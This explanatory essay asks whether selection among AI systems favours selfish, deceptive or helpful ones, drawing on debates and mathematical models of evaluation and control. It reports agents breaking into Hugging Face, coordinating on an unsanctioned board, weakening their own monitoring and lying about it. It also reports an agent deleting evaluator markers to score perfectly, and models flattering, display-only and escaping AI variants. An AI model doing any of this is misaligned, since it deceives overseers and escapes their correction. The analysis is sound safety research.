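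Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and hobbyists, customers and competitors affect which versions spread. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners domesticated crops and dogs without a central plan, and many of their choices were unconscious. He adds that people with different tastes select for different traits in AI, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. If criminals breed an AI for fraud, he blames the criminals, just as we blame tobacco companies for making cigarettes more addictive.

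Much of this disagreement is over words. Both sides expect some people to select harmful AI systems, and whether those systems count as domesticated makes little difference to the people they harm. The argument from varied tastes is more substantial, but it applies only to traits on which tastes vary. Buyers may disagree about how chatty an agent should be and still all prefer the one that reports the most success. If agents can report more success by hiding mistakes, thousands of independent buyers may all select for dishonesty without wanting it.

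Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception, because AI companies retrain their models when they find it. Whether retraining is enough depends on how much deception they find. Suppose 10% of a company's agents hide their mistakes, and these agents are copied 20% more often than the rest because their results look better. Copying alone would raise their share to 11.8% in one generation. If retraining then removed the habit from a fifth of the agents that inherited it, the share would drop to 9.4% and keep falling toward zero. If retraining removed it from only a tenth, the share would rise over the generations and settle at 40%. Selection favors hiding mistakes equally in both cases, and only the transmission term differs.

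Retraining may also miss the same kind of agent every time. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, compares imperfect control of AI reproduction to antibiotics, which favor resistant bacteria. For example, if 100 of 1,000 agents misbehave and tests detect 95 of them, removing those 95 leaves 5 misbehaving agents among 905. The tests can't detect these 5, so if they leave more copies than the others, they will spread, and repeating the same tests won't stop them.

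Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, and Müller and colleagues replied in July. They stress that testers can judge a complex AI system only by what it does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The statistics support them, since a system that passes 10,000 tests without a catastrophic failure could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. This estimate assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

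In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants the point but says the same was true of all breeding until recently, since people chose dogs by their behavior and knew nothing about their genes. The comparison is limited because a dog doesn't know that it is being judged for breeding, as an AI system might. A company can also deploy a million copies of an agent before discovering that it is dangerous, whereas a dog owner who finds out too late has one dangerous dog.

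The other main issue is how cautious to be. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want action based on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts consider the collapse of human society possible. They see the experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization as a reason to act soon.

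Boudry objects that this principle ignores the costs of caution. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to deaths from air pollution, and for pauses in the use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule, and both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry and Hendrycks still disagree about how bad an escape would be. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He admits one exception, our own ancestors, who used superior intelligence and technology to drive several large animals to extinction. That precedent worries Hendrycks, so it matters a great deal whether the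 obedient AIs could match the feral ones.

### Danger without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao titled a 2026 paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Selection could produce dangerous AI systems that are not selfish. An army that breeds AI systems for lethality may get perfectly obedient weapons that kill a great many people. Selection can also change a trait that nobody was thinking about, as when charging arithmetic agents for tokens made them less accurate. A hospital that selected its AI agents for short consultations might end up with agents that missed more diagnoses, although none of them gained anything at the patients' expense.

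A disease can also do great harm without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behavior of mammals far more complex than itself. Rabies is selfish in Hendrycks's sense because it spreads in a way that harms its host, but it wouldn't be selfish in the everyday sense, because it doesn't want anything. How we should protect ourselves from such a thing depends on whether it can make copies that people don't control, and little on whether we call it selfish.

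### Obedience and flattery

For now, most customers want AI systems that do as they are told. Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all push in this direction, so that AI systems have become obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of being annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. (A sycophantic model tells its users what they want to hear.)

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains why obedience might come more naturally to a language model than to an animal. An animal has to keep finding food and repairing its body or it will die, and natural selection has given it drives that serve its survival and reproduction. A language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own to preserve itself or dominate anyone.

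If this is right, selection for selfishness would start from almost nothing, which should make it slower, but it could still start. A goal that comes from a user can also harm everyone else. For example, an agent asked to make as much money as possible could cheat the user's competitors without having any drives of its own.

Flattery is a harder case because it harms the people who choose it. Suppose an honest AI assistant and a flattering one each have 1,000 users who ask about bad business plans. The honest assistant tells them the plans are bad, and 300 leave for another assistant. The flattering assistant praises the plans and loses 50. When the businesses fail a year later, most of the owners blame the economy. The flattering assistant has kept 250 more users than the honest one, so its developer has more money to build a successor that behaves the same way.

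Hendrycks expects AI systems to flatter people, because people reward statements they believe to be true, which aren't always true. A flattering assistant is selfish by his definition, since it spreads while harming its users, but on Boudry's account it is a domesticated product, bred to please people, like a cigarette. Flattery should spread under either theory, so we can't tell which is right by finding a lot of it.

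A better test would use traits that help an AI system spread even when its users would prefer to get rid of it. Hendrycks gives the example of two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so involved in daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. He expects the second to last. A buyer who foresaw this would avoid it. We could check by comparing how long easy-to-replace and hard-to-replace business software keep their customers, and how many new ones each attracts. If hard-to-replace systems lasted longer but new customers avoided them, selection could favor either kind. The choice may also belong to the seller, who could profit from making a product hard to leave even if every buyer disliked it.

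### Rogue agents at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in 2026 help show how well this kind of breeding works. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

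This is what Boudry and Friederich would predict. Like a breeder, OpenAI found unwanted traits in GPT-6.1 and refused to let it spread, despite strong competition from other companies. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Whether this counts as selection depends on where the new model came from. If OpenAI developed an earlier model in a different direction, the line that led to GPT-6.1 lost out to a rival line. If it retrained GPT-6.1 until the model passed, the lineage survived and the improvement was a change in transmission.

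Yet OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for months. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In July, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

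Most of these cases came before September, so they can't show that shelving GPT-6.1 failed to solve the problem, but they do show that OpenAI's earlier checks had let through agents that did things the company didn't want. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 20 the company described two other recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

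A reader of Boudry's essay cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The essay suggests a stricter test. In biology, deception serves an interest because deceivers leave more copies of themselves, and Boudry argues that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. By this test, the attack would be evidence only if we knew that the agents differed in some heritable way and that those that misbehaved left more copies as a result.

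The reports on OpenAI's agents establish none of these. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A model that has learned to seek high scores in training might do this without any competition between lineages. If the agents were running copies of the same model, what each happened to read on the message board, rather than any inherited trait, may explain why 700 joined in and 500 didn't.

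But successful deception can affect which versions survive, even if nobody has yet shown that it does, so Boudry goes too far in saying that nothing depends on it. If OpenAI had believed the agent that denied weakening its monitoring, the company might have left that version in service and built the next one from it. OpenAI would probably have retrained an agent that admitted weakening the monitoring.

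Rana and Singh offer a more detailed checklist for deciding when a group of agents could start to evolve: agents that can start new instances of themselves; prompts, memories or code that persist from one instance to the next; a source of variation; pressures that favor some variants; and access to outside tools such as web browsers or cloud computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly had outside access. Something may also have persisted between instances, since OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. If useful notes on the message board had spread more widely than useless ones, and agents had altered them along the way, the notes could have been evolving. The published accounts don't establish that this happened.

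Some of the earlier experiments come closer to showing selection for selfishness than anything reported from OpenAI does.

| Finding | Does it show selection? | Did selfish variants spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites in Tierra | Yes | Yes, at the expense of their hosts |
| Simulated users choosing instructions for AI assistants, in groups of 64 | Yes | Yes, at the expense of other users |
| Arithmetic agents that paid for tokens | Yes | No, terse ones did |
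| Models trained to write winning sales pitches | No, each was one model changing in training | Not tested |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly, by a breeder | No, the company held back a deceptive model |
| Misbehavior by OpenAI's agents | No, only behavior | Unknown |

The simulated users are the most relevant case, because they stand in for people choosing between AI assistants in a market. In large groups, most of them ended up with selfish instructions, which suggests that human choice could spread selfish AI without any AI escaping control. The assistants were loyal to their own users and selfish only toward other users, so breeding AI for docility would not prevent this kind of selfishness. However, the simulated users copied whoever had the highest payoff and, unlike real people, could not punish anyone, sign contracts or pass laws.

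A company that runs thousands of agents could test the dispute more directly. It could take versions that do their work equally well but hide mistakes at different rates, and let managers who don't know about the difference decide which to keep. In half the departments, auditors would check a sample of the agents' reports. If the dishonest versions spread in the unaudited departments and died out in the audited ones, Hendrycks would be right about the first group and Boudry about the second. The company could then vary the share of reports that auditors check to find out how much checking it takes for honest agents to outcompete dishonest ones.

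## When do mathematical models predict fitter or more helpful AI systems?

Cowen complained that the case for selfish AI rested on verbal arguments. Researchers have since built several mathematical models of selection among AI systems. None can forecast what will happen, but they make it easier to see which assumptions lead to fitter, more helpful or more deceptive systems.

In April 2026, Harris, a researcher at University College London's Institute of Neurology, published a model of AI systems that design their own successors. The model starts from a classic result in biology that seems to guarantee progress.

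### Fisher's theorem and its limits

The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection on its own can only raise average fitness. We get his result by putting fitness itself into the Price equation as the trait and assuming that offspring are exactly as fit as their parents. If f is the number of copies a variant leaves and f̄ is the population average, the change in one generation is:

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

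Variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the earlier three-model example, it rises until nearly the whole population descends from the model that leaves 3 copies. It then stops rising because exact copying can't produce a variant fitter than the best one at the start.

Average fitness can fall when copying is inexact. In organisms, most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so mutation lowers the average while selection raises it. The harm from mutation depends on how sensitive fitness is to small changes.

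We can picture this as a map on which every point is a possible variant and the height of the land is its fitness. The best variant sits on top of a hill, and offspring land a random distance from their parents. If the hill is narrow, most of them land well down the slope. For a bell-shaped hill, Harris gives the population's long-run growth per generation as:

H × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

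H is the height of the hill, and d is the number of traits that can vary. ν is the mutation variance divided by the squared width of the hill. With two traits, the exponent is 1.

| Hill | Height | ν | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and narrow | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Low and broad | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Tall and narrow, mutations a tenth as large | 2 | 0.01 | 1.81 |
| Low and broad, mutations a tenth as large | 1.2 | 0.0001 | 1.19 |

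With the larger mutations, the population on the tall hill shrinks by about a quarter each generation, while the one on the low hill grows by 9%. The low-hill population wins even though its best variant leaves 40% fewer copies than the tall hill's best. Biologists call this outcome "survival of the flattest". With smaller mutations, the tall-hill population wins easily.

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, observed both outcomes when they compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One population reproduced faster, but the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage to it as to the other. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per milliliter of a mutation-causing chemical. *Validating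 viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes an earlier experiment with the same result, in which computer programs in Avida competed at different mutation rates.

Something similar could happen to open AI models that many people fine-tune carelessly. A model that works well only when fine-tuned with exactly the right settings may have mostly poor descendants, while a slightly weaker one that tolerates careless fine-tuning may have mostly usable ones. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning hundreds of copies of each model with varied data and settings, then comparing how much the results vary.

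### Programs that design their successors

Harris thinks random mutation is a poor model of AI systems that design other AI systems. One round of redesign can produce a program that has little in common with its parent, and the number of possible programs is so large that a lineage will almost never return to an earlier design. Harris's model therefore arranges programs in an endlessly branching tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors. People can't change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

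Fitness doesn't have to rise in this setup. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, which is half as fit as its parent. Fitness then falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, approaching zero. Selection can't prevent this because each generation has only one variant. Real designers would try to do better, but they can misjudge a design. Harris also notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step toward a better design.

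A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its long-run success. Harris uses the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the very long run. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program Q has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. P's line is three times as large as Q's after one generation, but Q's overtakes it in the 14th and its lead keeps growing.

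The exponent is a geometric mean because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that doubles in one generation and shrinks to 40% of its size in the next has an arithmetic mean fitness of 1.2, but it loses 20% of its members every two generations. A single very bad generation can more than undo the growth from many good ones, which matters when AI systems fail together.

Harris then looks for conditions that make fitness rise. One candidate is that every program has a chance of at least η (eta) of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. But this guarantees little. If η is 10% and the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach is 2, it ensures only that the geometric mean of average fitness won't stay below 0.2, and average fitness can still swing up and down forever.

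A stronger condition, η-locking, does make average fitness converge to the maximum. It requires that every program have at least a chance η of producing a locked copy, which is as fit as the original and only ever copies itself. Suppose η is 5% and the maximum fitness is again 2. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95 every generation. At least 5% of unlocked programs' offspring are locked, so even with a fitness of 2, unlocked programs could multiply by at most 1.90, and the locked line would eventually outnumber them. The same argument works for locked lines with fitness ever closer to 2, so average fitness converges to 2.

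But in the long run, the share of locked copies in the population approaches 100%, so almost none of the population still designs anything new. The maximum is also only the best these particular programs can reach, and it could be low if they are poor designers.

Locking requires a copy to stay as fit as it was. Developers can store an AI model and run it again years later, but its fitness can change even if its weights don't. An exact copy of a spam filter, for example, loses its value once spammers learn to get past it. Harris's mathematical model gives each program a fixed fitness, so it leaves out this kind of interaction. It also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of different designs.

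The result also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new design can have so many offspring that they outnumber all the earlier locked lines. If most of those offspring are useless, most of the next generation can be useless too, and this can happen repeatedly. People who allocate computing power might prevent this by capping how much any one program's descendants receive.

The record of released models can't show whether real AI development meets these conditions, because it leaves out the designs that companies discarded, and test scores measure capability rather than fitness. A laboratory that uses AI to design AI could keep a better record by logging every successor a system proposes, including rejected ones, and how much computing power each later received.

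### When usefulness and deception both pay

Even when fitness reaches its maximum, people may not benefit. Harris proves that if usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and no program can do unlimited harm, average usefulness then converges to the level that goes with maximum fitness. That level could be far below the best possible. The limit on harm matters because a few very harmful programs can outweigh all the others. If each program is worth 1 unit to us but one in a million does 10 million units of damage, the average program is worth about −9.

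In Harris's clearest case of selection for a bad trait, a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from being useful and what it gains from deceiving its human evaluators. A program can have any combination of the two, and neither affects how well it designs successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection drives both to their maximum.

Suppose that usefulness can contribute up to 1.0 to fitness and deception up to 0.3. The best honest program has a fitness of 1.0, but an equally useful deceptive one has 1.3. If the two start out equally common, deceptive programs outnumber honest ones by almost 14 to 1 after ten generations. Deception doesn't have to make a program less useful, so people who look only at how much work gets done would notice nothing wrong.

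The result depends on deception carrying no penalty. Honest programs would win if learning to deceive reduced a program's usefulness by more than 0.3. They would also win if auditors found and deleted more than about 23% of deceptive programs each generation, because 1.3 × 0.77 is about 1.0.

Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that programs can't raise their fitness by fooling people. A program may still find a way to cheat the test. In one case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect invented tool results.

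### When helping people pays

In Harris's model, people choose what to reward. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, MIT, November 2026) describes when AI systems would help people even if helping slowed the systems' own reproduction.

The individuals in Lo and Zhao's model are AI instances, each a running copy of an AI model, and instances with the same policy form a lineage. Lo and Zhao call an instance's behavior self-directed when the instance spends all its earnings on making more copies, and aligned when it spends a share c of them on a service to people, such as maintaining a public health system. Both terms describe only what an instance does and don't imply any motive.

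Lo and Zhao show that machines won't necessarily treat us kindly just because they depend on us. Samuel Butler, who expected machines to gain supremacy over the world, had guessed that they would. If one lineage of AI systems makes people healthier and richer, they can build more data centers, but other lineages will use those data centers too, so the helpful lineage bears the whole burden of helping and shares the benefit with its rivals.

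Selection can still favor helping if AI instances sometimes fail together. Instances that share weights, chips or a power supply can all go down at once, and many may need people to restore them. If people restore the helpful ones first, a helpful lineage is less likely to be wiped out in a disaster, which can outweigh the small disadvantage of helping in normal times.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why a lineage might grow fastest when only some of its copies follow a rule of conduct. Suppose that in 80% of generations only copies that finish their task reproduce, and in the other 20% only copies that follow the rule do. Within a generation, every copy faces the same conditions. A copy that always does its task has the best individual chance of reproducing, but a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time reproduction depends on the rule. The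 lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies doing the task and 20% following the rule. If each copy that reproduces leaves three new ones, this lineage grows by a factor of about 1.8 per generation in the long run, compared with 1.5 for an even split.

In Lo and Zhao's model, each cycle of training and deployment has probability p of a shared failure. Suppose p is 2% and helping reduces an instance's earnings by 10%. After a failure, people restore every aligned instance but no self-directed ones, and a lineage can't restore itself. A self-directed instance leaves 1.5 copies in a cycle without a failure, and a restored instance leaves 1 copy after a failure.

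| Share of instances that are aligned | Growth, normal cycle | Growth, shared failure | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

The best share of instances that help is p/c, which is 20% here. Selection therefore favors some help, but most instances remain self-directed because failures are rare and helping takes a fair amount of resources.

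### How much accuracy and dependence does this require?

People make mistakes about which instances have helped, and AI systems may learn to recover without us. Let s be the probability that people restore an aligned instance and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-directed one. At s = 1 people never make a mistake, and at s = 0.5 they pay no attention to behavior. Let h be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. The aligned share that selection favors is then:

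p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

If the answer is below zero, the share is zero, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. Both mistakes and autonomy reduce the share, because they let self-directed instances recover without paying for the insurance. For any help to survive, accuracy has to satisfy:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping carries a 10% penalty, accuracy must exceed about 85.5% even if the lineage can't restore itself at all. If the lineage has a tenth of people's capacity to restore it, the threshold rises to 92.6%.

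We can rearrange the same condition to give a limit on autonomy:

h < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With perfect accuracy, selection stops favoring any help to people once a lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as people can. At 95% accuracy, the threshold is 13%. An AI lineage can therefore be much worse than people at recovering from a failure even when selection does not favor helping them.

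A lineage might reach the limit by investing in its own recovery. If the same resources protect it better when spent on backup systems than on people, selection switches abruptly from favoring investment in people to favoring investment in backups. Growth in the AI population can cause the same switch without any new technology, because more instances have to share the same number of human engineers.

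People may also stop checking which systems have helped, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from better-behaved AI whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao model the habit of checking as inherited and show that it dies out if those who check get no extra benefit. Inheritance from parent to child is an odd way to model human institutions, but companies could face the same problem. A firm that pays for careful audits may lose business to one that relies on its competitors' audits.

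Paying AI lineages for help in normal times works better than insurance. Suppose people reward an instance with B times its ordinary earnings, and direct rewards as accurately as they direct restoration. Selection favors full alignment if:

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

A reward of 12.5% is enough at 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, no matter how rare failures are. This is close to the model with contracts that Cowen asked for.

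The insurance argument depends heavily on instances in a lineage acting independently. Copies of the same language model may all behave the same way in the same situation, in which case a lineage can't insure just a fifth of itself. Lo and Zhao show that in the extreme case, where all instances act alike, selection favors either full alignment or none. With the same 2% and 10% and perfect accuracy, it favors full alignment only if the lineage's capacity to restore itself is less than 0.6% of people's, instead of 20%.

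People's reasons for restoring systems also matter. After an outage today, a company restores what its customers pay for, which may not be what benefits people in general. To apply the model, we would need to know how often whole model families fail together, how much human help contributes to the survival of instances, and whether an instance's past conduct affects its chance of getting that help. Lo and Zhao say that no data series exists for the kind of shared failure in their model. Cloud providers could start one by recording which AI services each outage took down and which came back first.

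### Enough help for people to survive?

Selection can favor some help but too little for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If there is no limit to how strong they become, people need an aligned share of at least:

harm / (harm + benefit)

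Here harm is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity, and benefit is the effect of a unit of aligned activity. If the two are equal, at least half of all AI activity has to be aligned. With failures in 2% of cycles and a 10% penalty, restoration alone can keep at most 20% of activity aligned.

Suppose instead that a unit of help does nine times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, so people need an aligned share of only 10%. If the lineage has 5% as much capacity to restore itself as people have to restore it, selection favors some help at any accuracy above 89%, but favors the required 10% share only above about 96%. Between those two accuracies, AI systems would keep doing some useful work while the human population declined to zero.

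AI can drive the human population to zero only if it can outgrow people without their help. If AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves more failed AI instances unrestored. AI then becomes less abundant and does less harm, so it can't eliminate people.

In between, the result can depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI instances, which made helping people more worthwhile, so growth in either population could reinforce itself. Across 1,000 runs that started from identical conditions and differed only in the timing of failures, 52% reached within ten human generations the level of alignment needed for lasting human growth.

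Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favored enough alignment in only 2.4% of them. When people also rewarded helpful instances with 20% of their ordinary earnings, the figure rose to 36.4%. Nobody knows the real ranges, so these percentages aren't probabilities of survival, but the comparison suggests that ordinary payments matter more than help after disasters. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces human population growth, and their model includes no mechanism for this.

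### Why strong penalties can backfire

For now, people can reward AI systems and can also refuse to run the ones they dislike. Lo and Zhao model this refusal as a penalty that removes some of the offspring of any instance evaluators judge to be self-directed. They compare four types: self-directed instances, compliant instances that actually help, display instances that only appear to help, and escape instances that reproduce outside human control.

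In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of instances. Helping reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, appearing to help by 15% and escaping by 20%. Appearing to help and escaping both avoid the penalty completely. The table gives the number of offspring relative to an unpenalized self-directed instance.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
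| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Selection favors compliance only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't offset what instances lose by helping. Because evaluators wrongly punish a tenth of compliant instances, a stronger penalty hurts them too, and it becomes safer to spend resources on a convincing appearance.

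Better evaluation removes the problem in this example. If evaluators misjudged 5% of instances instead of 10%, selection would favor compliance even with a 100% penalty. But if appearing helpful took fewer resources than being helpful, display would outgrow compliance at every penalty. The model assumes that evaluators never catch display instances, so better evaluation helps only by reducing wrongful penalties on honest ones. Evaluators who could also catch some display instances could use stronger penalties without favoring display.

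The effects of human control may fade once it ends. Suppose people stop restricting AI reproduction and restore instances without regard to their behavior. If helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, fully aligned lineages would shrink by about 92% relative to self-directed ones in that time.

### Repeated selection on an imperfect test

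In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied what happens when people choose models by their scores on an alignment test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", a loose term for anything in the model that affects its behavior. Every belief has a test signal, which raises or lowers the model's score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative. True value does not directly influence which models reproduce.

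Two numbers control the simulation. The correlation ρ (rho) between signal and true value measures how good the test is. The selection strength β (beta) sets how much test scores matter. A model with score F becomes a parent with probability proportional to e^(βF), so with β = 5, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen.

If signals and values follow a joint bell curve centered on zero, the deceptive share at the start is:

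1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

With a worthless test (ρ = 0), a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to about 17% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 0.8. When Eicher ran selection with the worthless test, the deceptive share rose from 25% to 35%, because selection removed many beliefs with negative signals and half of the remaining beliefs were harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

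In this version, the deceptive share ended up between 19% and 21% at every strength of selection, although stronger selection reached that range faster. The quality of the test affected the outcome far more than how strictly people applied it.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the pool, deceptive beliefs (those with positive signals and negative values) made up 32% of the final population. The starting share of deceptive beliefs was higher than 10%, because the clusters are spread out and the benign and neutral ones contain some too, so the increase was smaller than a rise from 10% to 32%.

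Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs didn't work by itself, and average true value fell slightly. Steadily improving the correlation between signal and value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with random mutation worked best. It reduced the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points, raised true value and left test scores about the same. Eicher didn't try the measures in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

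These results depend on the assumption that an AI system's true value affects its reproduction only through the test. In a real market, a system that did obvious damage would also lose customers. The mathematical model fits harms that appear late or fall on people other than the customers. To estimate ρ, researchers could compare the alignment scores of systems released a few years ago with independent records of the harm and good those systems did in use.

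### More search toward the wrong target

Mistakes in a test could matter more once AI systems search for their own improvements. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) simulated a population whose old behavior no longer suited its changed environment. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 behaved in the best way for the new conditions. When the population could adapt only as the descendants of these few spread, it took about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of its growth shortfall. It took 22 generations when individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, and about six when they also generated a new variant of themselves each generation and learned from there.

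The faster methods all assume that individuals learn in the right direction. Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluation has the wrong target, more search only brings the agents to the wrong behavior sooner. The agents' scores keep improving as they approach it. Selection on actual results can still correct the population, because the few individuals with the best behavior keep leaving more descendants.

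This correction is slowest when the mistake is small. Suppose the best behavior is to choose one of two actions 60% of the time. If the evaluation leads agents to choose it 70% of the time, selection at its long-run pace takes about 100 generations to reduce the population's loss to a hundredth of its size. If the evaluation leads them to choose it 62% of the time, the loss is much smaller, but the same proportional reduction takes about 2,700 generations. Selection can make this correction only if the lineage with the best behavior still exists, and developers may have already retired it because it did badly on their test.

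## Would unguided competition among AI systems lead to morally better ones?

In Lo and Zhao's models, AI systems help people only when people reward the helpful ones, restore them after failures or penalize the rest. By contrast, some writers expect unguided competition to produce morally good AI systems.

Competition is unguided when nobody sets it up or adjusts it to favor chosen traits. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi similarly distinguishes competition chosen for a purpose, as when a government lets companies compete so that customers get better products, from competition nobody chose, such as the competition for land in which farmers displaced hunter-gatherers.

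Good conduct by AI systems does not guarantee a good future. Scrupulously honest machines that feel nothing would behave well, but in a world made up of them there might be nobody to enjoy anything.

### From "favored" to "good"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the change. Anyone who argues that a trait is good because competition favors it needs a further premise, that what competition favors is good, which records of which systems spread can't establish. Hume's point doesn't show that this premise is false. If competition favors honesty, and we have other reasons to value honesty, then competition favors something good.

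The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's best-known defenders, attacked the same inference in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought the word "fittest" misled people because it suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley accepted that human sympathy had evolved, but he argued that our immoral feelings had evolved too, so evolution gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. He wrote, "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He concluded that society makes ethical progress by resisting natural selection.

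Huxley later compared civilization to a garden. A gardener holds back the competition among plants and decides which ones to grow, and the weeds return when the gardener leaves. If the same is true of AI, good behavior that people have bred into AI systems might not last once people lose control of them. Those who trust unguided competition have to explain why good behavior would survive without anyone selecting for it.

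### Does cooperation pay?

The best-developed explanation is that selfish agents do well by cooperating. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

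Whether it pays to cooperate with tit for tat depends on how likely the players are to meet again. The table shows the expected total score for three ways of playing against tit for tat.

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |

Once the chance of another round reaches two-thirds, no strategy does better against tit for tat than cooperating. But a population in which everyone always defects is also stable, because a lone cooperator gains nothing. With a 90% chance of another round, tit for tat can spread there only if more than about 5% of its players' encounters are with each other. Competition can therefore lead to either cooperation or defection, depending partly on the starting population.

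Robert Wright extended this reasoning to the whole of history in *Nonzero* (2000). He argues that biological and cultural evolution keep producing new ways for both sides to gain from an interaction. As people come to depend on more strangers, they have reasons to treat them decently.

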